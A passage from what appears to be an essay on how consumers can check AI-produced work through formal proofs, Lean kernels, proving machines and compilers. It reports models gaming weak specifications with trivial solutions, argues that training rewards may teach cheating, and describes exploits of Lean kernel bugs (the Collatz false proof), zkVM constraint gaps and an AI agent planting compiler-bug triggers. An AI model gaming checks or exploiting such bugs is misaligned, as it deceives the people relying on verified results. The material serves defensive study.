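A mismatch in the theorem is worse, because the consumer has a proof of something it didn't ask for. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looks at the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but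 a consumer that treated the presence of Lean code as a certificate for the main result would have been wrong for about 13% of the 290.

Consumers can check whether a short formal statement matches what they meant by reading it. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice that this is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

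Statements that depend on many definitions are harder to check. The AI company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The final statement is short, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked those of the most exotic groups. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

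That inference is reasonable for this theorem. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. A successful proof is weaker evidence against a definition that includes too much, since a longer list makes it easier to prove that every group is on it. Most software specifications have the same problem, because a weaker requirement is easier to prove and a successful proof doesn't show that the requirement was too weak. If the wholesaler specifies only that an invoice total is never negative, a program that charges every customer nothing will pass.

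Bursuc and colleagues found this kind of weakness in their benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, many of which a language model had translated from another language. A handful that they examined had trivial solutions, because the translation had lost something or the human author had never written down the whole requirement. They also inspected five successful programs for each combination of language and source. About 9% of their specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in roughly a quarter of the cases the model had proved its program correct for a task other than the intended one. When a specification was weak, the models often gave a trivial solution that met it.

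Translators also tend to repair mistakes silently. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests whether they preserve errors, such as the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the right answer is 9 · 5 = 45. Tolmach and Klaus recount that one translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Every specially trained translator in the benchmark made silent corrections, and those that handled correct statements best made the most.

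*LeanSide* (2026), a system that formalises students' proofs one step at a time, shows the same pattern. Experts judged that it had formalised 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often it had fixed a small slip, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product. It also turned some vague steps into stronger claims than the student had meant. Both changes are dangerous in a specification, because the consumer should see a mistaken or ambiguous requirement again before work starts.

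Asking other AI systems to check the translation may not be enough. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean experts soon objected. One looked at a book for which Meta reported 56% of the target statements done, and could not find an accurate one.

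A more promising test checks what follows from a statement. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a language model read the original sentence and propose claims that should follow from it and claims that shouldn't. They then translate these claims into Lean and check which ones follow from the formal statement. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ differs from 0³, so a single well-chosen claim is enough to reveal the error.

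On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of sentences and formal statements, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge detected 63.3%, and checking only that the statement was well formed detected 41.2%. If a fifth of a consumer's specifications were unfaithful, under 3% of those the method accepted would be unfaithful. The method can't certify a translation, because the test claims go through the same kind of translation as the statement, and Mohammad and Sheikh describe differences of convention that no such claim can reveal.

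### A fair summary has no formula

The wholesaler knows what it wants from the invoicing program but may have trouble writing it down. But for the summary of supplier reviews, nobody has an exact standard of fairness that a translator could get right or wrong.

Suppose the contractor's agent proposes a rule that each topic should take up the same share of the summary as it does of the reviews. If 90 of 300 reviews complain about late deliveries, three-tenths of the summary should be about lateness. A program can check this easily. But if a single review reports that a supplier's heater caught fire, the heater gets one word in a 300-word summary. The wholesaler could add a rule about safety. It might then discover that 40 of the most enthusiastic reviews came from a supplier's own staff, and need another rule for that. Each rule deals with a problem already found, and a contractor that wanted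 to favour one supplier could still satisfy them all.

Which facts are relevant depends on what the reader plans to do. A wholesaler considering dropping a supplier needs different facts from one that wants a lower price. Truth is hard to check for a different reason. Even when a statement is as clear as "The lorry arrived on 3 May", the consumer still needs a signed record from someone who saw the lorry.

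Rice's theorem does not apply here, because it concerns properties with exact definitions. More capable models may well judge fairness better, perhaps better than people do, but the consumer would still be relying on a judgement. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list verifying "semantic intent" among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes for agents working across organisations. They think more engineering alone won't close those gaps. For fairness this seems right, because the wholesaler and its suppliers may disagree about what is fair even when they agree on all the facts.

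### What a consumer can still get

The wholesaler can ask for certificates where they are possible and have everything else labelled as judgement. For the summary, the division might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence a program can check | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Every quotation is genuine | The place of each quotation in the reviews | Whether it misleads out of context |
| 90 reviews complain of late delivery | A list of 90 different reviews | Whether each one really is such a complaint |
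| The agent received every review | A fingerprint of the full set, tied to the run | Whether it gave each review proper weight |
| The summary picks out what matters | None | Everything |

This rules out invented quotations and missing files, so a human reviewer can spend the available time on selection and emphasis. The labels are important because a partial certificate can make people careless. De Millo and colleagues call this the Titanic effect: once designers believe that a system can't fail, they remove its safeguards, and any failure is then massive. They cite Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program to be verified. A wholesaler that saw only the word "verified" on the summary might likewise stop reading the reviews.

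Another approach is to reuse specifications that many people have already examined. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains definitions that human experts have checked, and Buzzard treats them as trustworthy. Only what a statement adds to Mathlib needs fresh scrutiny. This answers much of the 1979 critique. People read, discuss and reuse the definitions, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought essential can apply there, while a program checks the proofs that people don't want to read. Firms could share a reviewed specification of sales tax in the same way.

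Shared definitions restore confidence in the common parts of a requirement, but much of what a business needs is particular to it. De Millo and colleagues mention that the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. Mistakes in shared definitions also spread, and Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could undermine everything built on it.

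Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, add that a program should translate code into its formal model by fixed rules wherever possible. Correcting a mistaken rule repairs every translation that used it, whereas a language model's mistakes have to be found one at a time. In one case they describe, Claude had to write a formal model of a particular database's software and essentially reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper. The resulting formal model passed every check but had little to do with the software.

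The two firms can agree in advance on how to judge qualities such as fairness, for example by appointing an expert, as in proof-carrying contracts. The verdict is then final, but it may be wrong.

A looser method leaves the judgement to an agent and makes it easy to re-examine. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Niko Matsakis, who works on software at Amazon, considers the requirement that a warning appear prominently on every relevant form. "Prominent" is unlikely to have a mathematical definition, but an agent's opinion will probably catch many failures. Matsakis has the agent write an *evidence file* for each requirement, listing its reasons and the inputs it relied on. An ordinary program checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate, but nothing automatically checks the reasons.

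Matsakis built a small tool, Habeas Codicem, that works this way. If a function or test is labeled as linked to a requirement, the agent has to include it among the inputs, so it can't leave out an inconvenient one. If any input changes later, the check fails and the agent must reconsider. Other agents can also reread old reasons when nothing has changed, and as models improve they are likely to find things the first agent missed. Matsakis calls this a correctness ratchet.

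For the supplier summary, one requirement might be that it mentions every serious safety complaint. The evidence file would list all 300 reviews and show which complaints the agent considered serious. The check would fail if the review about the heater were missing from the list. It would still pass if the agent had listed the review but dismissed the fire as minor, though the wholesaler could find that dismissal in a minute instead of rereading every review.

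The method assumes a lazy agent more than a hostile one. Matsakis uses it on his own projects, where nobody gains from a bad rationale. But a contractor paid by one of the suppliers could write a persuasive explanation of why the fire didn't matter. In Advani's study, confident language was enough to mislead AI judges. The wholesaler should therefore decide for itself which inputs every file must contain and who rereads the reasons.

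## Whether a checker holds against a hostile producer

Even if the wholesaler has the right specification for its invoicing program, it still needs its checker to reject false proofs. With a certificate, the wholesaler depends less on the contractor's honesty and more on the checker. A dishonest contractor can study the checker and needs to find only one mistake that lets a false proof through.

Lean offers the best evidence on how well checkers withstand hostile producers. Its *kernel* is the small part that does the final checking. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in Lean cannot make it accept a false theorem. A mistake in the kernel itself can be very serious. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the kernel accepts a proof of "False", the statement that is never true, a producer can use that proof to establish any theorem, including that its program always charges the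 right tax.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found very few such mistakes in Lean for many years. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding them.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz rule halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

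On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

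The bug in the official kernel involved data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel turns such a definition into a simpler one, but it dropped some arguments when doing so and never checked them. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that Lean's logic was sound.

Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated bug that made it accept a malformed expression. The proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed only a week before the report about the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

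A second checker protects a consumer less well against fraud than against accidents. If two checkers each independently missed one accidental error in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. But a cheating producer searches for a file that gets past both checkers.

The second checker did make the search harder, since the proof had to exploit two different bugs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code. Using several checkers helps only if different people wrote them in different ways.

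*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Kumar used the false proof to help launch a company, and that reviewers who read it carefully, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. A consumer that accepts work automatically has no reviewer to notice the cheat.

### More bugs, mostly found with AI

Rocq, an older proof assistant, had similar trouble. People using Claude found seven bugs in its kernel in early 2026, as de Moura discusses in a March post, *Who Watches the Provers?*

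Lean's developers fixed many more bugs that summer. Their release note of 22 July 2026 describes one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's own models to find several others, including three listed in the release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026).

| Fixed in | Flaw | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| July | A malicious program could trick the kernel if both ran in the same process | Rechecking in a separate process was safe |
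| July | The kernel skipped some arguments of nested types (the Collatz case) | An older nanoda accepted the false proof, because of another bug |
| August | The kernel contained several other programming mistakes | Nanoda caught all of them |
| September | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on earlier questions | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| September | The kernel answered "no" to a malformed question it should have rejected | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
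| September | A counter in Lean's runtime, the software that runs the kernel, could overflow | Kernels built without this runtime were safe |

Nanoda caught most of these flaws, but twice both it and the official kernel accepted a false proof.

A producer can also mislead a consumer without any bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense with the blue marks that Lean's editor puts beside a checked theorem. The cause was a bug in a routine that extracts part of a text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

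Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about agents that are only trying to finish a task, but less so about a dishonest contractor, who can ask an agent to exploit one.

### Checking a stranger's proof in isolation

A Lean proof is source code that can include programs written by the proof's author. The ordinary way to check the proof is to have Lean process the file, which runs those programs even if the author is a stranger. They can change what later lines mean, or read and write files on the disk.

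Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

1. The consumer keeps its own copy of the theorem it wants proved.
2. Lean processes the producer's files in a sandbox and exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data.
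3. Comparator checks that the exported theorem matches the consumer's copy.
4. A kernel checks the exported proof, without running any of the producer's programs.

This protects the consumer from the first bug in the table, but the kernel still accepted the Collatz proof after export. According to Lean's notes on the August fixes, several other bugs survived export, so a consumer also needed an external checker such as nanoda.

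Some people suggested restricting the programs that a proof may contain. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can bypass the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition however it arrives.

In October 2026, the developers built isolated checking into Lean. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The `--paranoid` option also checks the project with four more kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

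### A kernel proved consistent

One of the four is con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Every type becomes a set, and everything of that type, including a proof of a theorem, becomes a member of the set. "False" becomes the empty set. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts can be interpreted this way. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members.

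Con-leche checks all of Mathlib with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and takes about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads.

The guarantee still depends on several things:

- The set theory must be consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes earlier work by Werner that translated a logic like Lean's into standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. Mathematicians can't prove such a theory consistent without assuming something else.
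- The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. In principle, a bug there could have let a faulty proof through.
- The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program may have bugs, like the overflowing counter in the table.

To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. A consumer that runs both kernels is at risk only if both accept the same false proof.

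Con-leche was one of the tools people used to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November 2026. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison. De Moura warns, though, that the current way of using external checkers doesn't scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether the defences will be enough. Max expects that within a year, an AI-written proof will pass comparator, attract attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take them at least 48 hours to expose. Max argues that AI companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that this kind of training tends to teach models to cheat.

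Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts have too many ways of inspecting a proof for a trick to survive them all. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about exploits buried in very large files. Even if Thomas is right, automated handoffs won't get that kind of expert scrutiny unless someone arranges it.

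### Whether to store proofs at all

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, draws a different lesson from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that proof assistants don't need to store proofs.

In the 1970s, Robin Milner designed an alternative, a programming language in which a theorem is a protected kind of object. A program can create one only by calling the functions that implement the rules of logic. For instance, one function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns "B". This restriction holds however badly the rest of the program behaves, so the program can discard each proof step as soon as it has carried it out.

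Supporters of stored proofs argue that an independent program can check them. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He sees stored proofs as a cumbersome backup that may also fail when needed.

De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this, since nanoda caught all the additional mistakes that OpenAI's model had found by then. Testers were looking for these flaws, so the result shows that a second checker can stop a false proof, but not that one has ever stopped a real fraud.

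Paulson's objection to the size of Lean's kernel is stronger. The kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in one of those rules. Isabelle, a proof assistant Paulson helped develop, constructs such types outside its kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Paulson acknowledges, though far fewer than some other systems.

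Lean's developers seem to be moving partly in this direction. Breitner has written a tool that builds Lean's complicated data types from five basic ones and proves that they behave correctly. It caught the two exploits of the September bug in which answers depended on earlier questions. Other developers are working on simpler kernels.

Stored proofs are more useful in a handoff than to someone working alone, for whom Paulson may well be right that they aren't worth the space they take up. Without a stored proof, the wholesaler would have to run the contractor's proof-writing program and rely on the programming language to protect the kernel from it. An exported proof is only data, so the wholesaler can give it to any checker, including one that didn't exist when the contractor wrote the proof. De Moura considers this separation between writing and checking a proof one of the main advantages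 of stored proofs.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, whose count of OpenAI's papers came up in connection with formal statements, proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a result:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the official kernel?

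Checking a proof can require a larger computer than the consumer has. Buzzard's post on the Xena blog describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A consumer without such a machine would have to trust someone else's check.

The third question is for catching proofs that leave something out. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that fills a gap in an unfinished proof, and a producer can also add its own axioms. Either makes a hard theorem easy to "prove", so the consumer has to check what the proof assumes.

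Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind the claims on its own AI-written website. Six kernels accepted every file. Applying the other questions showed that two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean and that thirteen sentences on the website claimed more than the files proved.

Eight theorems also relied on an axiom, although the website listed them as avoiding it. Lean's library had changed, so the proofs now relied on different parts of it, even though nobody had edited the files. The theorems were still correct, but under a contract that prohibited the axiom, the same file would have been compliant one month and in breach the next. The two firms should therefore specify the version of Lean as well as the theorem.

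This is one website and its files are small, but it suggests that honest producers should worry about ordinary mistakes more than kernel bugs.

### Missing equations in proving machines

Proving machines (the zkVMs that produce receipts for their runs) can fail even when the cryptography works. In a machine used in practice, the record of a run must satisfy hundreds of thousands of equations. If one equation is missing, a dishonest producer may be able to prove a run that never happened.

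Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe such a gap in a machine called OpenVM. One of its instructions adds a 12-bit number to a register. In 12 bits, −1 has the code 4,095, which OpenVM splits into two parts:

255 + 15 · 256 = 4,095.

The second part has four bits, so it must be less than 16, but OpenVM's equations didn't require this. A producer could replace 15 with 31, which gives 255 + 31 · 256 = 8,191, and then prove the result of adding the wrong number.

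Ordinary testing can't reveal this gap, because an honest producer uses 15, gets the right answer and generates a valid proof. A tester has to try to cheat and see whether the verifier rejects the attempt.

*ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents a tool that automates this kind of test. The tool writes a program that does the same calculation in two ways, such as finding the remainder when a is divided by b + c and by c + 0 + b, so the results must agree. It then corrupts one of the calculations while the machine is running and checks whether the verifier accepts the proof. In one test, RISC Zero proved that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, when the right answer is 2.

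Hochrainer and colleagues found eleven bugs in three of the six machines they tested. Three were soundness bugs, which let a false claim through. The other eight were completeness bugs, where the machine crashes or fails to prove a valid run. These don't deceive the consumer, but they can prevent an honest producer from delivering. RISC Zero had already passed security audits, yet its developers classed one of the bugs as critical and paid a $50,000 reward for it.

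Wen and colleagues search more systematically. They use the definition of the machine's instructions and the way the proof system encodes numbers to derive 60 requirements that the equations must enforce. Their tool, BEAK, creates programs in which each requirement applies, then alters the record at that step. It found 25 of 37 known bugs, while Arguzz found 5. It also found 14 new bugs in six leading machines, and the developers have patched all 14. Since BEAK missed 12 of the known bugs, more unknown ones probably remain.

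Tools have also struggled to find flaws in equations that people write by hand. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested six tools on 70 real vulnerabilities in code written in Circom, a language for writing such equations. When they isolated the faulty code, the tools together detected 32 of the 70 (45.7%). In the 56 whole projects that still compiled, the tools detected the vulnerability in only 11 (19.6%). Many runs failed with errors or took too long. The wholesaler therefore shouldn't take much comfort if the contractor reports that its code passed an automated security scan.

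Formal verification should eventually do for proving machines what con-leche does for Lean. So far, most of this work proves parts of the equations correct and leaves other important components unverified, according to Kolozyan and colleagues.

*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal in September 2026. Payy's own equations were correct, but the proof system it relied on had a bug.

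### A valid proof of the wrong program

A proving machine's receipt covers only the compiled program, so if the compiler makes a mistake, even a flawless machine will prove the wrong calculation.

To study how much this matters, Tan and colleagues collected 88 known bugs that make the Rust compiler, or the LLVM software it relies on, produce wrong code. They found that 48 of these bugs made a test program give a wrong output on the proving machine SP1, and 46 did on Jolt, another proving machine. Many of the others had no effect because they involved instructions that these machines don't have.

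Existing programs seldom trigger these bugs by accident. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 programs from popular SP1 projects with both the faulty and the repaired compilers. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the machine code was byte-for-byte identical. In the other 105, either the differences didn't affect the code or the outputs agreed on every input tried.

Deliberate attacks were more successful. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write small changes that looked like ordinary improvements, left the meaning of the source code unchanged, and triggered a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. In four cases the program gave a wrong output, and in eight it failed on a valid input.

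One of the four was a photo editor that proves which edits it made to a signed photo. The agent added a faster way to adjust brightness. The change was correct in Rust, so a reviewer who read it, or even formally verified it, would have found nothing wrong. But when the program was built with the faulty compiler, a request to darken the photo as much as possible left it unchanged, and the machine could then prove that the original photo was the darkened one.

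The wholesaler faces this risk if the contractor's agent both improves the forecast program and runs it. The wholesaler should itself compile the program, with a compiler whose known bugs it has looked up, and use the fingerprint of the machine code. A fingerprint of the source code won't help. Tan and colleagues recommend treating the compiler as part of the trusted base. Switching off the compiler's optimisations would avoid many mistakes, but the programs would run more instructions, and proving them would take too much computation.

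### Repairing the damage

Developers fixed most of these bugs quickly once they knew about them. It can be much harder to find out whether anyone had exploited a bug beforehand.

| What failed | What the consumer received | What it can do after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A proof assistant's kernel | A complete proof that exploits the bug | Check the stored proof again |
| A proving machine's equations | A short proof that looks like any other | Ask for a new proof, or rerun the program |
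| The compiler | A valid proof about the wrong machine code | Compile again and compare the machine code |

If the wholesaler kept the contractor's Lean proof, it can recheck the proof using the repaired kernel, without the contractor's help. If the kernel rejects the proof, the wholesaler can see where it fails, much as Gopinathan could reduce the Collatz file to a short proof of False.

A succinct proof is harder to investigate because it doesn't contain the record of the run. Wen and colleagues point out that the verifier has already accepted the forgery, and the consumer has nothing else to examine. Repairing the equations doesn't expose old forgeries. After the RISC Zero bug, the developers changed 43 files and moved every client to a new version, but a consumer with doubts about an earlier result would still need a new proof or a rerun. If the input was private, the consumer can't rerun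 the computation itself, and a producer that cheated has reason to refuse.

Compiler bugs are easier to deal with. The wholesaler can compile the old source code with the repaired compiler, and if the machine code is the same, the old proofs are unaffected. If it differs, the wholesaler must check whether the difference changed any results it relied on. Manufacturers of attested hardware may never fix its weaknesses to physical attacks, because they regard such attacks as outside what they promised to prevent.

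The wholesaler can prepare for all this when it accepts the work. For the invoicing program, it should keep the exported proof and the exact theorem. For the forecast, it should keep the source code, the machine code and the sales data, so it can rerun the program if the proving machine turns out to have been faulty.

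## What it costs to produce and to check certificates

Keeping old proofs and source code takes little more than disk space. The larger costs are writing the specification, producing the certificate and checking it, and in a handoff different parties usually pay for them. The wholesaler pays for the specification, because only the wholesaler knows what it wants. The contractor pays to produce the certificate and will include that in its price. The wholesaler pays for checking, as does anyone else who later relies on the same work.

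The length of a specification is a poor guide to how much work it takes to produce or check a certificate. For Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, humans wrote one line of Lean, which states the theorem, and the proof has 13 million lines. Buzzard's Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a claim in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof. A specification of sales tax might also be long, but the wholesaler could reuse it for every invoicing program it orders. The wholesaler doesn't have to write a specification for the forecast, because the program it wants run is the specification.

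### Producing a formal proof

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs. Most solutions were under 100 lines, and longer ones failed more often.

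Part of the gap between languages comes from who finds the small steps of a proof. Dafny and Verus leave them to a solver, so the producer writes less, but the consumer has to run the solver again and trust it. Lean's kernel only checks steps that the producer has already found.

These rates are now out of date. Even then, models were improving quickly at the narrower task of adding only what the proof needs to a finished Dafny program. The best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. By 2026, agents were writing verified programs as large as the TLS 1.3 software that Philipp describes.

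According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents finished a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens (pieces of words). At an assumed price of 25 dollars per million tokens, that output would cost 150,000 dollars, or about five dollars for each of the 29,500 theorems in the final proof. Input tokens would add to the cost. The goal of Buzzard's project at Imperial College London, which is funded from 2024 to 2029, is only to reduce the theorem in that time to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. Smaller jobs need far fewer resources. Anthropic's researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions.

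Proofs about software are most useful where testing is weak. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, cites SampCert, which proves the correctness of programs that generate random noise. Statisticians add such noise to published figures so that nobody can work out an individual's data. A slightly wrong distribution looks much like the right one in a test, and bugs of this kind have destroyed privacy guarantees in real systems. SampCert took over 12,000 lines of proof, but anyone who publishes statistics based on private data can use it.

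lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that Claude wrote in Lean with little human guidance, needed only a short specification. Its main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. (A program that doesn't compress anything also satisfies this, so the theorem doesn't replace tests of the format.) Kiran Gopinathan, who later shortened the false Collatz proof, had an AI agent attack lean-zip with more than 100 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find an overflow in Lean's runtime, and a way to bring down lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

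### Checking 13 million lines

Checking a certificate usually takes less computation than producing it, but the Fermat proof was too large for Buzzard's computer and would be too large for most small consumers' machines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's figure of 5 hours and 52 minutes for a clean build on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory, or about 563 core-hours. An eight-core office computer would need almost three days, if it had enough memory.

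If a machine of that size rents for five dollars an hour, the build costs about 30 dollars. The larger obstacles are that the wholesaler then depends on the cloud company to run the check honestly, and needs someone who knows how to set it up.

A consumer may be able to avoid most of the build. Dvořák (2025) compiled Mathlib in 6.5 hours on an older computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and in 15 minutes on a new one with 32. The con-leche kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The machines and versions differ, but the gap suggests that most of the build time goes to working out proof steps rather than checking them. A small consumer could therefore ask for the exported proof, which already spells out the steps, and build only its own statement of the theorem. Checking the very largest exported proofs is still hard, as de Moura warned about external checkers.

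The producer also has some control over how much time and memory the consumer needs for checking. Claude's agents proved each theorem in isolation, which let many of them work at once. As a result, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of material elsewhere in the project, and more than 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. About 11,700 files set their own limits on computing time, some as high as 2,000 times Lean's default, and a few have no limit. A contractor that rushes in this way saves its own time but makes checking slower for everyone who uses the work. The wholesaler could prevent this by putting a maximum checking time and memory size in the contract.

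A checker could also check the proof in pieces. The platform that Claude's agents used checks each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it relies on are true, so no single check needs much memory. Someone must then confirm that the theorems don't rely on one another in a circle, or A could follow from B and B from A without either being true. Checking only a sample of the theorems would not be enough. If one of 29,500 theorems is false, a 1% sample misses it 99% of the time, and that one theorem may invalidate the result.

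Certificates can also need maintenance. When Claude moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair. A wholesaler that only wants to keep its evidence can store the old version of Lean with the proof, but if it wants to build on the proof, it will have to pay for repairs or make the contractor responsible for them.

### Proofs of model inference

For a proof that a provider ran a particular language model, producing the certificate takes far more resources than any other step. The table gives results published since 2024. Most are the developers' own figures for their systems, collected by Xia and colleagues. A dash means I have no comparable figure.

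| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | – | under 200 kB |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 s for about 32 tokens | – | – |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | about 0.30 s per token | – | – |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about 14 min, projected | 1.8 s per layer, at width 128 | about 83 kB |
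| DeepProve (2026 rerun) | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 1,615 s for 512 tokens | 3.8 s | 16.7 MB |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s per token | – | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

The systems ran on different hardware with different levels of security, so readers can't use the table to rank them. Wang's NanoZK projection assumes a graphics chip that the experiments did not use.

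The Attestable figure would be a large advance, but it is the company's own. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Attestable labels its benchmarks "alpha". As of 12 August 2026, Attestable had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the benchmarks. It also had not said which proof system it uses, so nobody could review the system's soundness.

Reported proving speeds can exclude much of the total time. When Xia and colleagues reran DeepProve, it proved 57.1 tokens a minute, close to the 64 that its developers report. At that rate, 512 tokens take nine minutes, but the whole job took 27. DeepProve first runs the model to record its intermediate values, and the reported rate excludes that time.

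When they reran zkLLM, they found that in the version of the code they used, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass. A consumer that relied on this version would not know which model had produced its answer. The measured time does not include any time a fix would add.

### Where the time goes

AI chips are fast because they multiply short numbers, often only 8 or 16 bits long. Proof systems calculate with remainders, and in many of them the numbers are about 256 bits long, so the chip has to do many short multiplications for each long one. Most provers also don't use the part of the chip that makes AI fast.

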